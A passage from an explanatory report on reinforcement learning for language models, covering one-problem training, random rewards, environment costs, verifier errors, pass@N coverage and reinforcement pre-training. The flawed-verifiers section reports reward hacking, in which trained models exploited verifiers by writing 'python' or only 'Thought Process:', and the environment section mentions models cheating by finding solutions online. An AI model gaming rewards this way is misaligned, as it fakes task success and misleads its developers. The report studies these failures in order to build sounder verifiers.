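One of the best problems is fairly easy. The task is to calculate wind speed from the wind pressure on a sail, which mainly requires finding the cube root of 2,048. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model usually reached that step. The answer key gives 12.8, but the cube root is closer to 12.7.

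The model learned to give the expected answer almost every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. It overfitted only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed a correct solution with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems still read normally. An extra term in the training formula that encourages varied output seems to have kept the scores rising. Without it, they improved little after step 150.

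On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, the full method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 36.0% to 74.8%. Training with the variety term but without the reward raised it to 65.4%, so about three quarters of the gain had nothing to do with the problem. Part of the explanation is formatting. On one test problem, the untrained model kept repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer.

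The correct reward still helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced the expected answer with 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, the score reached only 57.0%. With 929725, which the model never gave, the score reached 64.4%, about the same as with no reward.

Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tested individually, 12 raised the MATH-500 score by about 28 points or more. The model almost never received a reward for the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard. The team had first trained a model on all 1,209 problems to rank them, so choosing the best one took far more material than a single problem.

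*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on a single problem designed to combine several sciences worked better, and in some tests it beat training on much larger datasets.

### Gains from random rewards

For some models, correct answers matter even less than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. An OLMo model gained only from correct rewards.

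Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much the model can gain by changing a token's probability in one update. A common limit is 20% above or below the old value. A token with a probability of 10% then stops being reinforced at 12%, but a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. With random rewards, this asymmetry gradually strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. Qwen's mathematics models often wrote code as part of their reasoning, which happened to improve their answers.

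Other researchers suspect that the gains come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen MATH-500 problems in pretraining. On newly generated calculations, the same Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards but only slightly and erratically with random ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise suggests that training with meaningless rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It attributes the gains partly to the model's strength, because a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

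None of these explanations fully accounts for the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers, and tested copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training. Early in pretraining, RL achieved little even with correct rewards. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

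Mao and colleagues compared a copy of a model from the end of pretraining with one trained on 5 billion more tokens in mid-training. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had generated the rollouts, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Individual runs varied widely. One run raised the later copy from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain in that group of 16 runs was only 4.5 points.

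These findings limit what the one-problem experiments can show about the data wall. A model can make large gains from one problem when earlier text has already given it the ability, and the 5 billion tokens of mid-training greatly changed how OLMo-2 responded. Llama-3.2-3B gained little from either one problem or 1,209. So very few problems can be enough to bring out an existing skill, but that doesn't establish how many a model would need to learn a new one.

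### How developers build and check environments

A model can't learn to operate accounting software by solving math problems, so developers who want new skills need new environments. For a 2026 report published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who worked at companies that build environments, at large AI developers, or at newer, smaller labs.

To build an environment, engineers first decide what the model can do, such as run code, click buttons or search documents. They then create the files, applications and data it will use. They often package everything in a container, a self-contained software setup that they can copy and reset for every rollout. For each task, someone writes the instructions and a grader. In a copy of a travel website, for instance, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom apartment in a city on certain dates, and the grader would compare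 the model's choice with the correct listing. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often supports just one.

The builders then have to check that the task is solvable and has the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model never solves might be impossible, so a person who hasn't seen the solution may have to try it. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping tasks once their pass rate reaches around 70%.

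Builders also have to look for ways a model could cheat. A coding model might find the solution online or in a later version of the repository, where programmers had already fixed the bug. Interviewees considered resistance to cheating the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of checking.

### What environments cost and who makes them

Barber and Denain collected prices from their interviewees and other reports:

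| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to about $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which also reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of sites to train its ChatGPT agent. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 new companies that build environments. Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor sell them too, and AI developers build many of their own. Software companies also work with AI developers on their own products, as Benchling does with Anthropic on tools for biologists.

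Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and the compute to train on them would cost about as much again. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 each time a developer uses a task, or $2,400 for five uses. Developers with their own chips probably pay less per token, and Mechanize has an obvious interest in making expensive tasks look sensible.

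On the same assumptions, training once on each of 500,000 tasks would generate 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2's pretraining set. Many of those tokens would repeat each other, but a modest number of human-made tasks can still use an enormous amount of compute.

Environments are therefore scarce in a different way from text. The web contains a limited amount of writing, but people can keep making tasks as long as someone pays them. Money doesn't seem to be the main limit, since Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Interviewees said finding experts was easier than supervising them. Managers had to make sure that contractors weren't getting a language model to write the tasks. One interviewee complained about many buggy website copies that were useless for training.

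### Flawed verifiers

Every new task needs a verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers tend to reject correct ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, an automated attacker found an incorrect solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

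Random errors often do little more than slow the model down. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. The average reward is then 1 − b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7 and the training signal has 70% of its normal strength. At J = 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%.

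Errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. In a controlled test, a verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a sound verifier, because writing the word was easier than solving the problem. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it. In another study, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers beginning with a standard reasoning phrase. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

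A formal proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

Verifiers also become less reliable as the models they grade improve. One model-based verifier detected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Builders may therefore have to recheck each environment for every new generation of models. This makes trustworthy tasks harder to supply than the price of writing one suggests, especially when a verifier has to assess quality, as with reports or designs.

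### Tasks made by programs and models

Automation could reduce the human work. Code repositories are a natural place to start because they record programmers' changes, often along with tests. A program can find a change that fixed a bug, restore the code to its state before the fix and have a model try to fix the bug. The test for the bug should fail before the fix and pass afterwards, while the other tests should keep passing.

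In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues created bugs instead of looking for old ones. They altered working code automatically and kept the changes that made existing tests fail, which gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified after learning to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts at some of these tasks. This training didn't use RL, but the tasks and tests could support it.

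People still had to write the 128 repositories and their tests. Automation produced almost 400 tasks per repository, but many of them must involve similar code. Weak tests are also a problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker could use wrong solutions to pass at least 25% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, another large collection of coding environments. When a language model wrote extra tests to close such loopholes, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution.

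*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets the model invent its own problems. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The problem is then to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The computer can check the answers by running code, so nobody has to write an answer key.

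The same model creates and solves the problems, and it receives rewards for both. It gets no reward for creating a problem that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for creating a problem is 1 minus the model's pass rate on it, so a pass rate of 25% gives a reward of 0.75. This encourages the model to create problems that are hard but solvable, and the problems can get harder as the model gets better at solving them.

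The method started with one trivial example program and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and raised the model's average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The mathematics scores rose most, although the model had trained only on code problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained only about 3 points. Qwen also gained more than Llama in the one-problem experiments, so some of its improvement may again have come from skills it already had.

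Zhao and colleagues describe their method as using zero data, which is true only of the RL stage. The model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human text and code. People also designed the three kinds of problem and the Python interpreter that checked the answers. The method works because a computer can run any program the model generates, and few other subjects have such a universal checker.

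### Tasks that nobody can repeat

A reliable checker may not be enough either, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming, when it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted. He accepts that models see less good visual data in pretraining and that video takes up a lot of context, but he thinks too little attention goes to the fact that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point.

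Programming meets this condition because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository. If they all practiced the same purchase on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build a copy of the site, but that takes a lot of work. Patel expects models to do this work themselves once they program well enough, so he thinks their progress in using software could soon speed up.

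Some skills have no such solution. An attempt to build a business, win a court case or run an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and the model can't repeat it with one decision changed to see whether that decision made the difference. Patel connects this to how inefficiently current training uses rollouts, because people learn such skills from far fewer attempts than RL would need.

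Supporters of the current approach reply that a model doesn't have to practice every skill separately. Training on millions of tasks in thousands of environments might teach it to plan, recover from mistakes and learn quickly from whatever it reads during a job. Patel presents this argument and calls it an open empirical question. He counters with a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel doubts that training on office tasks will prepare a model to build a company if training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare it for long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

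Better simulators are another answer. Vedder proposes that robots first learn by imitation, then practice with RL in simulators built from real-world data. A robot can attempt a physical task only slowly, but developers could run many simulated attempts in parallel. However, physical objects are probably much easier to simulate than voters or customers.

Patel proposes a similar idea, which he calls "dreaming". A model would build practice environments based on what it had seen at work and then train in them. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that practices dozens of imagined moves for each real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner. But he considers the idea speculative because the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

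His other suggestion is self-distillation, a version of the method that Hübotter and colleagues used with error messages. After a long session, the model has learned a lot from its context. Training then teaches the original model to make the same predictions without that context, so the method needs neither a grader nor repeated attempts. A user might simply approve or reject the model's work at the end of a week.

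Patel had become much more optimistic about the pace of progress by November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted superintelligence by 2030, mainly because he expected AI to automate AI research. That automation might lead to models that learn from fewer attempts. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result.

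### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can't take AI beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness goal or a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plan.

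Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs made by people and generated 100 million more through RL. It therefore used human data very efficiently, but it could make as many attempts as its computers allowed and verify them with a formal proof checker. An agent learning about someone's health could not make attempts that freely or verify them that way.

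Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their approach on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it as it works. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with Patel's hope that models will practice in worlds they generate themselves.

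The usual objection is that neural networks forget old skills as they learn new ones. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a podcast discussion, Charlie O'Neill of the AI infrastructure company Baseten said this happens after hundreds of small updates, whether a model learns by imitation or by on-policy distillation. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, RL changes the parameters less, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge. Another guest, Beren Millidge of Zyphra, said a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers have to train a new base model. Sutton believes forgetting is "totally curable" with methods his group has developed.

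A limited form of learning from experience already works. Cursor's autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns which of its suggested edits programmers accept. O'Neill also said that Cursor tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. These systems learn one kind of task from a huge number of users, which is much easier than learning the particular habits of one company from a few weeks of work. They still depend on human input, but people supply it by doing their ordinary jobs, without having to write training tasks.

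## Whether RL adds abilities or selects among existing ones

An agent that learns from its own work can make up for missing text only if RL gives it abilities it didn't gain in pretraining. If RL just makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, pretraining limits its abilities, and a developer who wants to raise that limit needs more or better text. If RL can also build new abilities, the developer can keep improving the model by adding tasks and compute.

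RL seems to both add abilities and select among existing ones. In subjects that pretraining covered well, it mostly makes a model pick its better solutions more often. It can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it almost never managed before, if the model already has the skills and succeeds at least occasionally.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this question with pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N rollouts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@N with a large N measures coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at all. If RL only makes solutions the model can already find more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@1024.

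Coverage can even fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a test has two problems. RL makes the model much better at problem A, but the model also gives up an unusual method that sometimes solved problem B:

| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Someone who asks each question once would prefer the trained model. But further RL can't restore the model's ability to solve problem B, because no rollout solves it any more.

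Lucky guesses inflate pass@N. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer about 64% of the problems correctly within 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would answer about 99% correctly within 16 attempts.

Finite sampling causes errors too. A model that fails a problem 1,024 times in a row could still have a pass rate of almost 0.3% on it, so zero successes don't prove that the model can't solve the problem. With unlimited attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so pass@N is informative only when N is a practical number of attempts.

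### Original models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the original models they were trained from, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (N = 1), but as N grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at N = 128. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

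To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 problems on which its pass rate was below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one rollout contained valid reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the same was true of five of the six problems they could judge clearly. For only two AIME problems, they also calculated how probable the trained model's rollouts were under the original model, and found that these rollouts resembled ones the original was already likely to write.

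By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its original version across the whole range of N. So a model of this size could learn things from a stronger model's text that it had not learned from RL.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same pattern. It examined 29 GSM8K problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, with an average pass rate of 23.5%.

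Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the original model still had higher coverage at large N. They left open whether much more RL would reverse the result, and suggested that better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might help.

### Longer training and harder tasks

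*ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve. The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that ProRL's successes came on synthetic reasoning tasks where the original models did poorly, whereas Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

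Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation under controlled conditions. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then ran RL on stories of various lengths and counted a rollout as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on stories of 2 to 10 operations. Training on stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer stories by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training stories were too hard. RL therefore expanded coverage only when the tasks were slightly beyond what pretraining had taught.

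Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, looked at what happens when a model has every skill it needs but has never combined them. The skills were two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 58201 becomes 82015, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 58201 becomes 88201. After supervised training, the models performed each operation almost perfectly. RL then rewarded them for carrying out sequences of two to four operations without a mistake. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results depended on whether it had seen any worked sequences before RL:

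| Worked sequences before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Without examples, the model never produced a correct sequence, so it had no reward to learn from. With 100 examples, RL greatly increased both accuracy and coverage. With 300, RL mostly made the model more reliable.

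Very few successes can be enough for RL to improve a model. Gemma-3-1B also scored zero on the test problems without worked sequences, yet RL raised its accuracy to 47.6% on average. Qu found in the logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 rollouts. If it solved each of those only once, it had succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model could already produce a correct answer, but only once in 21,000 tries, which is too rare to be useful. The practical question for the data wall is how rare a success can be before RL stops finding it, and that depends on how many rollouts a developer can run.

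Shen and colleagues tested RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model had favored from the start. For all but the smallest models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL, and spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it further.

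### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with 1,024 rollouts per problem, before and after RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. They tested Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Besides mathematics, they used BoxNet, a planning task in which the model directs colored boxes to their targets.

| Model | Test | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@1024 before RL | pass@1024 after RL |
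|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen | AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen | AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen | BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma | MATH-500 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma | AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma | AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma | BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

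Coverage fell on five of the six mathematics comparisons and rose on BoxNet for both models. The AIME figures are weak evidence because each year's test has only 30 problems. Qwen's fall on the 2024 test comes from two counting problems, one of which the original model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its rise on the 2025 test also comes from two problems. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce differences this large about half the time.

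Some changes on single problems were far too large to be chance. Before RL, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet problem, and afterwards it solved the problem 749 times. Another problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The original Qwen solved it 375 times, at least once by sorting the list first. A version of Qwen also trained on programming never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow.

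To see how RL changed Qwen's reasoning, the team collected 16 responses from before RL and 16 from after it for each of 240 questions. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped similar strategies, without being told which responses came from before RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three methods before RL, including binary search, and only binary search afterward.

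In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. This is an upper estimate of how often RL introduced something new, because 16 responses can easily miss a strategy that the original already uses. A strategy it uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such samples, and a second set of 16 responses from the original would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

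Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. When RL makes one strategy more likely on a training problem, the preference carries over to similar problems. For any two strategies and a single training problem,

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)ᶜ

where c measures how much the two problems overlap. With many training problems, the effects multiply.

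For example, suppose training makes searching through cases nine times as likely relative to algebra, and a new problem has an overlap of 0.5. Search then becomes 9^0.5 = 3 times as likely relative to algebra on that problem. If the model previously used search 75% of the time, it now uses it 90% of the time. The pass rate rises from 75% to 90% if only search works, and falls from 25% to 10% if only algebra works.

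The same shift can therefore improve performance on one task and hurt it on another. It can also raise or lower coverage, because pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. A small shift toward or away from the right strategy can determine whether the model solves such a problem within 1,024 attempts.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. The library of strategies is fixed and finite, the model's representations of problems don't change during training, and no training problem's representation is a combination of the others'. The coverage theorem also assumes that the model always succeeds once it chooses a valid strategy. Because the library is fixed, the theory can't settle whether RL invents strategies. It does show that coverage can grow without new strategies, so a higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that RL invented any.

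### Beyond the trained subject

Pretraining teaches thousands of subjects at once, so RL can't fully replace it unless gains in one subject carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues checked their mathematics-trained models on 14 tests from other areas. Qwen improved on 8 of them and Gemma on only 4, although both had trained on the same problems. The team also trained copies of both models to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B:

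| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Qwen after imitation | Gemma before | Gemma after RL | Gemma after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
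| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Some losses seem to reflect changed habits rather than lost ability. On one ToolUse question, the original Qwen made the single correct call. The trained model made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, which counted as a failure. Some gains may be superficial too. Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading test, rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after mathematics training, more likely because its answers were better formatted than because it read better.

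Imitation did far more damage than RL, lowering Gemma's score on all 14 tests and Qwen's on 10. A possible explanation comes from the strategy model, in which RL strengthens every strategy that earns a reward, in line with what the language model already preferred, while imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher happened to use. The scores of zero may exaggerate the loss, since the imitation-trained models wrote out long reasoning on short-answer tests. But imitation also taught more mathematics, bringing Qwen to 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, nearly twice what RL achieved.

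In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord guesses that RL teaches narrow skills deeply, and he cites DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems as an example. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that could beat anyone at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about countless subjects that nobody had chosen to test, so a better score on one subject usually meant improvement on many others. Ord expects this link to weaken as developers rely more on RL, with fewer surprise abilities like those users found in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

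The evidence only partly supports his guess. Training on mathematics improved Qwen's programming and planning, which a purely narrow method wouldn't do. But Gemma's results show that such transfer is unreliable, and the same training made both models worse at following instructions.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence that language models aren't limited to what people have already written. Models proved conjectures that had been open for decades, using arguments that no training text contained. These results don't show how much RL contributed, because larger pretrained models, longer thinking and many parallel attempts also increase the chance of finding a proof. To credit RL, we would need to know whether the same pretrained model could have found the proof without it in a similar number of attempts, and we can't learn that from the proof itself. A new proof may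 also combine known techniques in a new order, which Qu's experiments show a model can learn to do through RL.

These proofs don't refute Ord's conjecture either. Computers can check formal proofs, so he would expect RL to reach superhuman depth in mathematics. Discoveries in the natural sciences could be better evidence of breadth, but they may depend as much on databases, software and human guidance as on the model's training. Progress in subjects outside the RL training would test the conjecture more directly.

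### How early RL can start

If RL depends on what a model learns in pretraining, it matters how much pretraining the model needs first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them high-quality mathematics. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and trained each copy with RL on mathematics problems.

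RL began to work surprisingly early, raising accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% after 4 billion tokens. After 10 billion, RL alone did as well as the usual imitation followed by RL, although the model had seen no worked solutions to the training problems. In a blog post of the same title, Bansal (2026) adds that training was unreliable between 4 and 10 billion tokens. Some runs didn't improve the model, and the published scores for copies in that range are the best of four runs.

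On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, early RL improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points but never matched imitation. Bansal and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. Pretraining a model four times as large raised scores but did not increase the gain from RL. Keeping the original size and adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain much larger, and RL then matched imitation.

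The study also bears on the dispute about coverage. When RL started directly from a pretrained copy, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose, but when it followed imitation on the same problems, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the imitation stage causes the narrowing. It can't be the only cause, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested went straight from pretraining to RL and still lost coverage. Those models had seen far more text, so they probably had less left to learn, and 32 attempts may be too few for the original model to catch up with the RL-trained one.

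Zhang and colleagues measured how much pretraining text on a new topic RL needs. They pretrained models on arithmetic stories in one setting, such as a zoo, and varied the share of simple two-operation stories in a second setting. When those stories made up none or 0.1% of the training data, RL failed to extend the model's skills to the second setting. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, RL taught the model to solve stories in that setting with up to 20 operations. If this holds for real subjects, a developer needs some text on every topic but can use RL to teach much of the difficult reasoning.

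Mid-training can supply such preparation with less compute than starting pretraining again. In the same study, dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest stories. For stories only slightly longer than those in pretraining, accuracy was highest when 20% of the compute went to RL and the rest to mid-training. For the hardest stories, a much larger share of RL worked best.

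People don't have to write all of this preparatory material. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) first trained agents without reward to predict the results of their own actions or reflect on their choices. On three sets of tasks, these agents performed better after the same RL than agents that had only imitated expert demonstrations.

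## Using reinforcement learning on existing text and to write new text

Most of the RL described so far needs tasks that people or programs have prepared. Ordinary text could supply far more tasks, because a developer can cut off any passage at any point and treat the real continuation as the answer. RL can also train a model to write new training text from old. Both approaches get more out of a limited supply of text, but they use a lot of compute. Rewriting a text also adds no knowledge of the world beyond what the text and the models involved already contain, unless the new text has to pass a check against something outside them.

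### Reasoning before the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a paper from Microsoft Research, turn next-token prediction into an RL task. Suppose a text on the remainder problem reads "7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴, which is 9". Training with reinforcement pre-training (RPT) then goes like this:

1. The training program hides everything after "which is".
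2. The model reads the rest and writes eight rollouts. In each one it reasons about what might come next and then commits to a prediction. One rollout might work out that 7⁴ is 2,401, or 13 × 184 + 9, and predict "9". Another might expect the words "easy to calculate".
3. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the start of the hidden text, and 0 otherwise.
4. The rewards go into an ordinary GRPO update.

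Ordinary pretraining would also make "9" more probable here, but the model would have to produce it without doing the calculation first.

Many tokens are easy to predict without any reasoning, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find the uncertain positions and trained mainly on those. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. In 1,000 steps, the model made at least 2 million rollouts to predict about 256,000 tokens. If a rollout averages 1,000 tokens, each predicted token takes about 64,000 FLOP per parameter, more than 10,000 times the 6 FLOP needed in pretraining.

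The gains were modest. The starting model had 14 billion parameters and could already reason at length. It correctly predicted 20.4% of the hardest tokens in held-out mathematical text without reasoning first, while the RPT model correctly predicted 23.8% after reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. This lowered the model's score on a set of reasoning questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, while RPT raised it to 56.3%. However, the two methods did not use equal compute, and the baseline was weak because imitating short human solutions had probably taught a reasoning model to stop reasoning at length. The result shows that RPT does less damage to such a model, but not that a model learns more from text through RPT than through pretraining.

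### Rewarding a better prediction

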